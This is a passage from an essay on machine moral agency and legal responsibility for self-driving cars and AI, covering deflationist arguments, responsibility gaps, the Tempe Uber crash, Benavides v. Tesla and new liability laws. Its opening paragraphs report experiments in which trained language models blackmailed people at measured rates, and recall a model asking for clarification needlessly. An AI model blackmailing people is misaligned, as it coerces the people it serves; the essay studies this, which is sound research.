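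They also discuss whether a model might memorize the constitution without internalizing it, and so recite it perfectly while acting against it. Among their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. They conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". That is reasonable, but a model can recall the content without internalizing it. Further training by reward improved recall without improving the open answers, and early versions of Google DeepMind's model could list the desired traits well before they reliably showed them in conversation.

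People can also internalize a rule without understanding it. Someone may feel that breaking their family's table manners is wrong and have no idea what the manners are for. To tell the difference in a model, researchers could pair right answers with reasons that are just as fluent but irrelevant, for example that blackmail is wrong because it clogs the mail server. If misconduct still fell to 3%, the benefit would come from the habit of deliberating, whatever the deliberation was about. If it stayed near 15%, the content of the reasons would matter, and it would be worth testing whether the model trained on the mail-server reason would blackmail people by post, where that reason doesn't apply.

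## Are the designers the moral agents?

Somebody has to choose the reasons that go into a language model's training, just as somebody has to choose which road users a car will protect first. Deflationists think these people are the moral agents. Evans and colleagues end their 2023 chapter by moving the "locus" of a car's moral agency to the humans who design, manufacture and deploy it.

Designers are adult humans, so they are moral agents whatever they build. The more interesting claim is that they are the moral agents behind what a self-driving car does. On this view, if the car swerves into a cyclist, any wrongdoing was the designers'.

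### The missing premise

The argument for this claim has roughly five steps:

1. The car doesn't understand why harm matters, or even what its own symbols stand for.
2. Nothing can be a moral agent without this understanding.
3. So the car is not a moral agent.
4. What the car does can still hurt people or treat them unfairly.
5. So the moral agency behind what it does lies with its designers, manufacturers and deployers.

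Step 5 doesn't follow. A lion that kills a walker has hurt somebody and is not a moral agent, but there needn't be a moral agent behind the death. The argument needs another premise that connects the car to people in a way that the lion is not connected to them.

The lion example shows that one possible assumption is false, namely that every morally important effect has a moral agent behind it. On that assumption, if the car isn't the agent, someone or something else must be. Talk of moving the locus of agency suggests something like this.

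A better candidate for the difference between cars and wild lions is that people decided in advance how the car would treat others, and knew roughly what they were doing. This is true of many cars but no wild lions, and it fits the usual conditions for responsibility. But whether it is true of a particular machine depends on how much its designers decided and could foresee, so deflationists can't establish their conclusion just by showing that machines lack understanding.

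Evans and colleagues also think that if machines could make moral decisions, they would be responsible for what they did, and that calls for legal personhood would follow. Neither consequence follows. Moor thought that a machine could act from ethics although nobody could blame it, and someone can hold that view without supporting legal personhood for machines.

In 2023 Evans and three colleagues wanted to "dispossess" machines of moral agency, but three years earlier the same four, writing with Ebru Dogan, had referred to the "functional moral agency" of autonomous vehicles. They were discussing how far ahead a car should predict, since swerving to avoid one crash can cause another, and they doubted that its functional moral agency had to extend much past the immediate future. They also described a "division of cognitive labour" in which the designers choose a principle and the car acts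 on it.

The car hardly changed between the two descriptions. "Functional" may always have been a hedge, like the later claim that the car behaves "as if" it were a moral agent. But the earlier description better reflects the fact that the car itself estimates how badly each person in front of it would be hurt. No designer has ever seen those people. Someone can deny that this is moral agency and still accept that the designers didn't make the estimates.

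### Entities, surrogates and tools

Deborah Johnson, who holds that machines behave but don't act, thinks computers meet four of the five traditional conditions for moral agency but fail the one about mental states, because they have no intentions to act that arise from freedom. Unlike Evans and colleagues, she doesn't want to move all the moral interest to the makers. Unlike a rock, which falls because of the laws of nature, a program does what it does partly because somebody meant it to. She therefore calls computers moral entities and wants people to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together.

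That seems right for most accidents. Suppose an owner ignores a car's warning to clean its cameras and sends the car out in heavy rain. The designers may have made the warning too easy to dismiss, but the owner still dismissed it.

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers with lawyers and stockbrokers, who act as surrogate agents by pursuing a client's interests within the limits of a role. A program likewise receives information from its user and works towards something the user wants. If a human surrogate is careless or exceeds their authority, the client can sue. Johnson and Powers infer that programs need standards of diligence and authority too, perhaps before anyone uses them. They also note that a stockbroker often has to find out what they need to know, whereas the quality of a program's information depends on its code and its user.

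It is unclear whose surrogate a self-driving car is, though. In 2020 Evans and colleagues used the idea of a surrogate to explain why passengers expect their car to favour them. But a client who tells a lawyer to lie shares the blame for the lie, so if the car is the passenger's surrogate, passengers should sometimes share the blame for what it does. The 2023 chapter leaves passengers out of its account of blame. That is reasonable for someone who hails a robotaxi without knowing which profile it uses, but less so for an owner who chose the egoist setting.

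Fossa (2018), in *Artificial moral agents*, distinguishes two approaches to artificial moral agents. On the Continuity Approach, they are basically the same kind of thing as human moral agents. On the Discontinuity Approach, the two differ essentially because machines are things that people make and use. Fossa places Johnson and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson on the discontinuity side. Bryson thinks people should avoid making robots into moral agents because people will own them and answer for them. Evans and colleagues also put themselves near this approach. Fossa thinks the Discontinuity Approach gives a clearer understanding of the machines, although machine ethics has to assume some continuity to get started.

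### Why build them at all?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons that machine ethicists give for building machines that can reason about morality. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have this ability.

One reason given for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots are moving into hospitals and other places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without taking on a moral role. Corti, for example, is a program that analyzes the caller's speech and breathing during emergency calls to estimate whether somebody is having a heart attack. A human operator then decides what to do. Similarly, a therapy dog can work in a care home without anyone considering it a moral agent.

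Another reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is that it would stop them from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers should instead make the machines safe or restrict where they work, just as lawnmowers have guards and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries, and call them "safe robots". They also find it inconsistent to argue both that robots need moral reasoning because nobody can predict what they will do, and that the public will trust them once they have it.

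Their best example concerns misuse. A woman has been drinking at home with her partner, who becomes violent. She runs to her car, but it detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. A machine that blocks immoral use can make serious mistakes about what is immoral, and the person it overrules may have no time to object.

Evans and colleagues cite this critique with approval, but their own theory departs from it. A lawnmower guard protects everyone equally, whereas a car that can't avoid hitting somebody has to distribute harm between people, and the instruction to "make it safe" doesn't settle who should bear that harm.

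*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply by eight machine ethicists and commentators, who disagree with one another almost as much as with the critics. Fossa, one of the eight, points out that Corti isn't a counterexample, because it only advises a person. The problem arises when a company automates a whole task that requires moral agency when humans do it. The company can leave out the moral side or try to build some moral sensitivity into the machine, and Fossa prefers the second option.

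Fossa also has a good example against "safe robots". A patient with a clear mind decides to stop eating and let herself die, and her robot carer keeps feeding her against her wishes, but so gently that nothing unsafe happens. Susan and Michael Anderson add an example in which a robot rightly does some harm by pushing a small child over to stop him from running in front of a car.

The Andersons build ethical principles into machines, but they say that their machines lack the qualities that make humans responsible, that this is a good thing, and that the people who designed and built a machine should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. Deflationists about responsibility blame the same people, but they disagree with the Andersons about whether a machine should contain anything that deserves to be called an ethical principle.

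Winfield, who also contributed to the reply, locates the ethics in the designers' intentions. If a girl is staring at her phone and someone stops her from walking into a hole, the act is good because of the care behind it. A robot that did the same would have no intentions, but it would embody the good intentions of its designers. This account fits the girl's case because the designers intended to keep people in general from falling into holes, even though they had never heard of her. It fits less well if the robot grabs a plumber who is climbing down to mend a pipe, since nobody intended that. Byford adds that when a system learns its behaviour, it may be impossible to find the designers' intentions in it.

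Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep unpredictable machines in restricted settings, such as the Go board to which the program AlphaGo is limited. Erica Neely doubts that this can work for machines built to do many different things, and her doubt looks stronger now that language-model agents write code, send messages and give medical advice. Alejandro Rosas thinks it would be unwise to create a machine that could learn every kind of fact, including what hurts people, without also knowing that hurting them is bad.

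Some of this dispute is about labels. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group to maximize happiness. They count it as a simple artificial moral agent and think engineers could probably build it already. Evans and colleagues would call much the same car a tactical system with a utilitarian profile. Formosa and Ryan would rather ask which machines should have which moral skills, and where, than argue for or against all such machines at once. That is more useful than a moratorium, but it leaves open who is responsible when the car swerves.

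### What designers decide when a machine learns

The missing premise may be that people settled the car's behaviour in advance. The table compares what they settle for a tactical planner with hand-set weights, a planner that engineers tune on data, and a system that learns its behaviour from examples, such as a network that maps camera images directly to steering.

| What needs deciding | Hand-set planner | Tuned planner | Learned behaviour |
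|---|---|---|---|
| Where the machine may work | Designers | Designers | Designers, and often customers |
| Which features matter morally | Designers | Designers | Training, on data that designers chose |
| How much each feature counts | Designers | Training, within a formula that designers wrote | Training |
| What to do when people's interests conflict | Designers | Designers | Training, sometimes guided by a written document |
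| How much risk is too much | Designers | Designers, using injury data | Designers, when they decide whether to release it |

The premise is close to true of the hand-set planner. It also remains fairly accurate after tuning, since Evans and colleagues keep the form of the reward function fixed so that engineers can still explain what the car does. They suggest that outside standards could specify which kinds of collision the fitting process should allow or forbid. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* also proposes a formal function for ranking a car's options, on the grounds that deep learning doesn't inherently reason with moral concepts. Engineers who build cars this way keep most of the list under human control.

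Much of the list does not apply to learned behaviour. The people who train such a system decide what it learns from, how to test it and whether to release it, but they may never decide what it should do in a particular case. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers trained a model to ask for clarification, and it began to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?" Nobody had chosen that behaviour, although the researchers had chosen the training examples and could choose not to release the model.

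*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* asks whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Designing such a machine seems more like owning a dog than writing a rulebook. A dog's owner doesn't decide whom it bites, and it would be strange to say that the dog's agency lies with the owner. But the owner does decide whether to let it off the lead near a playground. Similarly, the designer decides to let the program rewrite itself, which is usually riskier than writing a fixed program, so it would be odd if the machine's autonomy alone removed the designer's responsibility.

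Deflationists would do better to drop the claim that the machine's moral agency lies with the designers. They could say instead that no moral agency belongs to the swerve, and that people are responsible only for what they did, such as training the system, testing it, selling it and releasing it. This avoids the bad inference. It also leaves open the possibility that all those people might have acted reasonably and somebody might still get hurt.

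### The responsibility gap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as computers grow more complex and people are less able to control them or intervene, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for what the computers do. Machines that learn are the clearest case, because what they learn after leaving the factory may depend on events that no manufacturer could have known about. If the machine can't be responsible either, there is a "responsibility gap", meaning that no one is responsible for what it does.

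Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrongly, and the more it chooses for itself, the less they control it. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the weapon out but didn't select the target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

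This is a bigger problem for deflationists than for their opponents. Someone who thinks machines could be responsible, as List does, can at least hope to fill the gap by holding the machine responsible. Deflationists have ruled that out, so they can fill the gap only if enough people are responsible for what the machine does.

There may also be too many designers to single out one as responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Suppose a car fails to slow down for a man on a mobility scooter. The firm that labelled the training images had no category for scooters, the engineers assumed that "wheelchair" would cover them, the test route happened to avoid the hospital, and a manager cut the last week of trials because the results had been good. Each mistake was small and fairly ordinary, and none would have hurt anyone without the others.

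Many hands and learning machines make it hard to assign responsibility for different reasons. An investigator with enough time and access could work out what each person contributed to the scooter accident. With a learning machine, even a perfect investigation might find that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The rules in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* help with many hands because they make everyone who designs, develops or deploys a machine share responsibility for it. They also require these people to take account of the social setting in which the machine will work. But sharing responsibility doesn't solve the problem of learning machines if nobody was responsible for the harm in the first place.

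### Is there really a gap?

Perhaps there usually isn't a gap in responsibility, because people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing each particular one. Suppose a company runs 10,000 cars, each driving 20,000 kilometres a year, and its tests suggest one serious misjudgement for every 10 million kilometres. It should then expect 20 serious misjudgements a year. It can't know where they will happen, but it can hardly call any of them unforeseeable.

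Whether the company is to blame for those 20 misjudgements depends on the alternative. If human drivers would have made 60 over the same distance, releasing the cars was probably justified, and an injured pedestrian may have nobody to blame. The same is true of someone who suffers a rare side effect from a good vaccine, and few people think that makes vaccination wrong. The company still owes the pedestrian an explanation and must try to prevent further accidents. Sparrow could answer that war is different because soldiers who kill owe it to their enemies to ensure that somebody takes responsibility for the deaths. But a commander who uses a weapon with a known error rate has accepted that rate.

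Sparrow's comparison with parents also fits badly. Parents can't change what their grown-up children care about, but after the San Francisco crash Cruise changed the software that ran 950 cars. As long as a company can change its machines' software, it keeps some responsibility for how they behave, and it bears nearly all the responsibility for a second accident of the same kind. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download and alter gives up this power, and so should think harder before releasing it.

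This leaves failures that testing did not reveal, even as a statistical rate. Learned systems probably produce more of these than hand-written ones. If the designers took every reasonable care, these failures leave a gap in responsibility, though it is often fair to ask whether it was reasonable to release a system they understood so poorly.

Someone could also accept responsibility before the machine acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a model based on medicine's advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A military commander would write an "advance control directive" setting out what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for anyone to supervise it, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention.

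Before signing a directive, commanders would have to work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials, which Devitt wants run at a speed that suits human thought. A program that responds to cyberattacks would run in slow motion so people could go through each decision, while months of undersea surveillance would run fast. Devitt admits it is an open question whether these systems are predictable enough for this, and that a directive might not explain behaviour that nobody expected.

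The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients sign for risks to their own bodies, while someone who signs for a weapon accepts risks to other people who haven't agreed to them. Signing also doesn't make it fair to blame the signer. A junior officer who signs for a system that nobody understands is a scapegoat. The proposal's main merit is that people who know they will have to answer for a machine have a strong reason to find out what it does.

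A third group of philosophers wants engineers to build in human control from the start. *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* (Battaglia, 2026) discusses their principle of *meaningful human control*, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven have worked out in most detail. On their account, a person needs the right knowledge and intentions, and the capacity and opportunity to act on them. Being present while the machine works, or even making a real causal difference, isn't enough.

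This rules out some popular arrangements. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini want a human to be a weapon's "failsafe actor", who steps in when it malfunctions. The equivalent in a car is a passenger who must take the wheel in an emergency. Byford cites research suggesting that passengers may not stay alert, and thinks it may be safer never to hand control back to them at short notice. A passenger with half a second to react has no real opportunity to intervene, so closing the gap by blaming them would be unfair.

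It would be better to give control to people who have time to use it, such as the engineers who can stop a whole fleet when the first reports come in. They won't save the first victim, but unlike the passenger, they can meet all the conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set.

### Whom people blame

All these replies depend on people looking past the machine to the humans behind it, and they may not be willing to. Evans and colleagues think that humans naturally project moral agency onto machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe it cares about them.

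The people who build self-driving cars seem fairly resistant to the idea that the cars are moral agents. For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts about cars that decide whom to kill. Of the 46, 33 had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, 10 worked in related fields and 3 were regulators. The interviewers didn't ask anyone to agree or disagree that a car's fatal decisions really come from outside it, for instance from its programmers or its data, but 16 said that they do. One said that decisions "are not made by AI, they're made by the designers of the AI". Another compared the car to a lion, which can kill people without having moral rules.

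Both remarks deny that the car is a moral agent, but only the first identifies the designers as the moral agents instead. The expert who mentioned the lion noticed the missing premise, or at least reached it by accident, and also said that the AI was "acting for someone else".

The other 30 didn't raise the point, but they didn't necessarily reject it. People also find it easier to say that "humans" are responsible than to say "I am". One participant thought it would be very hard to trace who had forced a car's decision, and wondered whether it was somebody on the ethics committee or the person writing the code. In Milford and colleagues' study, six experts opposed letting cars make these decisions, partly because nobody could see how the cars made them. Some others would have preferred the machine to a human driver, provided they could find out why it acted as it did.

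To find out whether a machine that seems to have a mind draws blame away from its makers, researchers would need an experiment rather than interviews. They would describe the same crash and the same careless company to two groups of people, but tell only one group that the car "thinks", "decides" and "feels sorry". If that group blamed the company less, the car's apparent mind would be reducing the company's blame for the same conduct. If it blamed the car more and the company just as much, deflationists would have less to worry about, since people wouldn't be dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

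Companies can also use a machine to obscure their own responsibility when nobody thinks the machine is a person. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* examines cases in which people use automated systems this way. Its clearest example is Facebook's response to complaints that its advertising system let customers buy racist adverts. The same problem can arise when a school district evaluates its teachers by algorithm. Courts that use such systems can avoid the problem by making clear who is responsible for them, and a carmaker could do the same before its first car leaves the factory.

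## Whom does the law hold responsible?

The law is a useful test of deflationism, although legal liability differs from moral blame. If the people behind a machine are responsible for what it does, courts and legislators should be able to identify them and determine what each of them owes.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was looking down.

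According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software classified every object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the class to give the object a goal. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along the lane. The software predicted each object's path from its goal and past positions. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay still. Pedestrians had no goal either, unless they were near a crossing.

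The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then as "other", switched between the two several times, and then classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object. For about four seconds it predicted that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane, while she was walking towards the car's lane.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study of the same crash, found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even away from a crossing, the car could have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

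The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because a false alarm might otherwise make the car brake violently. The software gave Vasquez no warning during that second. By the end of it, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

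The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. When a British research centre re-created the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

This case strongly supports deflationism. People decided in advance which road users the software would assign goals to and when the car would brake. They could also foresee the danger. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators sometimes encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained to expect this. Engineers later changed the software so that it kept an object's history and could assign a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original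 time of impact.

### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. But the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

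The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years.

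She did bear some responsibility. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and that she was reading work messages. Either way, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber was also much to blame. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber had disabled one safeguard and weakened another, and it relied on a lone operator to make up for both. Research on automation had long shown that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and that they get worse as the machine gets better.

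### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position can become what Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

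One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full.

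The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Most of the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents only after months of inquiries, and suggests that moral crumple zones form most easily just after a highly publicized accident. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

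Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and Vasquez is an imperfect example because she could probably have prevented the crash. The problem is that criminal responsibility stopped with her, not that she was held responsible. The case also differs from a responsibility gap, because there were several candidates for responsibility in Tempe and prosecutors charged the one in the driver's seat.

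Part of the explanation may be that it is easier to prove a crime against someone on video looking at her lap than against an organization over its "safety culture". This is a guess, since Polk gave no reasons.

### A jury divides the fault

Civil courts have a tool that criminal courts lack, which is that they can divide fault into percentages.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet, according to Electrek. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

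In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, as Expert Institute explains. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot badly. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, they objected to its name, which suggested it could do more than it could, and to Tesla's failure to restrict it to the kinds of road it was meant for. In Evans and colleagues' terms, the engineers had specified an operational design domain but let drivers use the system outside it.

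In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled and wasn't a defendant. The jury put the harm at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo, and Tesla owed its share:

0.33 × ($59 million + $70 million) = $42.57 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million, so more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punishment rather than compensation. Punitive damages come close to blame, even if liability alone may not amount to it.

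In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, objects that the verdict would give carmakers a duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal court may have to decide whether designers owe the public that duty.

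Nobody in the case proposed assigning any fault to the car itself. The jury divided it all between a driver and a company, as deflationists would expect. But the amount a company pays depends on more than how badly it behaved. In most states, a driver who is mostly to blame for a crash can't recover any damages. If McGee had died instead, and a jury had divided the fault the same way, Tesla would probably have owed his family nothing for the same design.

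### Rules that name someone in advance

Both cases began with a search for somebody to hold responsible. Several newer laws settle part of that question before anyone gets hurt.

| Law | Who has to answer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The firm that gets the car authorized, or a licensed operator | Partly in force, with the rest planned for the second half of 2027 |
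| California AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 1777 | The manufacturer of a driverless car | Police notices since 1 July 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | The manufacturer, or an importer or other supplier if the manufacturer is outside the EU | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The British Act does the most to remove the moral crumple zone. While an authorized car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. Instead, regulators can fine the firm behind the car or withdraw the car's authorization. A firm that hides safety information from regulators commits a crime, and individual managers can be guilty too. This rule is aimed at conduct like Cruise's incomplete account of its San Francisco crash.

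Users lose this immunity if the car issues a "transition demand", an instruction to take over, and they don't respond in time. If the demands come too late for people to react, users will again be a crumple zone, taking the blame for crashes they couldn't prevent. The Act would not have helped Vasquez either, because it protects users of authorized cars and hers was a prototype.

The Act doesn't require a car to understand anything. The government has to write safety principles that aim for driving at least as safe as that of "careful and competent human drivers", and a car with only tactical ethical sensitivity could meet that standard. If someone is injured, a British law from 2018 makes the car's insurer pay the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim gets paid without having to find out which engineer made the mistake, but owners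 may bear some of the cost through their premiums.

California's AB 316 is the closest a statute comes to deflationism. If somebody sues over harm that an AI system caused, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system can't argue in defence that it acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame other people. So the law removes a bad excuse but doesn't close the real responsibility gap. Tesla could also still make its main argument, that the driver was to blame. And because the law covers users as well as developers, a small business that relies on a chatbot could be sued instead of the company that trained it.

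When a driverless car makes an illegal turn, there is no driver to ticket. Under California's AB 1777, a police officer can now send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must pass on to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice isn't a fine, but the department controls the company's permits. California counts a company that fits self-driving technology to somebody else's car as the manufacturer, so the notice would go to a firm in Uber's position, not Volvo's. That seems right, as Volvo didn't write the software.

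The EU directive applies to software, including AI systems, as well as to physical goods. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This directly answers Matthias, who thought that learning machines would leave nobody responsible. Manufacturers are not liable for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit this exception.

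The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination on its own, so it wouldn't apply to the coffee machine that never serves old women. Those customers would have to rely on equality law, which usually applies to the service provider. The café might then have to answer for a choice that the machine's designers made.

### Laws against machine personhood

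A few American states have ruled out holding the machine itself responsible. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, as well as to animals and features of the natural environment.

These laws prove little about moral agency, though deflationists may welcome them. Companies are legal persons although they feel nothing, and so are small children, although nobody holds them fully responsible. A legislature could deny personhood to a machine that understood ethics perfectly. The laws also don't specify who must answer for what a machine does.

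Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and make the owner or user responsible for the harm the systems cause. Developers and manufacturers would be liable only if they were negligent or if the system's design, construction or instructions were defective. A company couldn't escape liability just by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

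The bill treats machines as Evans and colleagues do, but it places most of the responsibility on owners and users instead of designers and manufacturers. This is fair enough to an owner who ignores a warning to clean the car's cameras. It is much less fair to an owner who bought the car without knowing how its planner weighs a child against a passenger, and who would have to hire an expert to prove that the weights were a defect.
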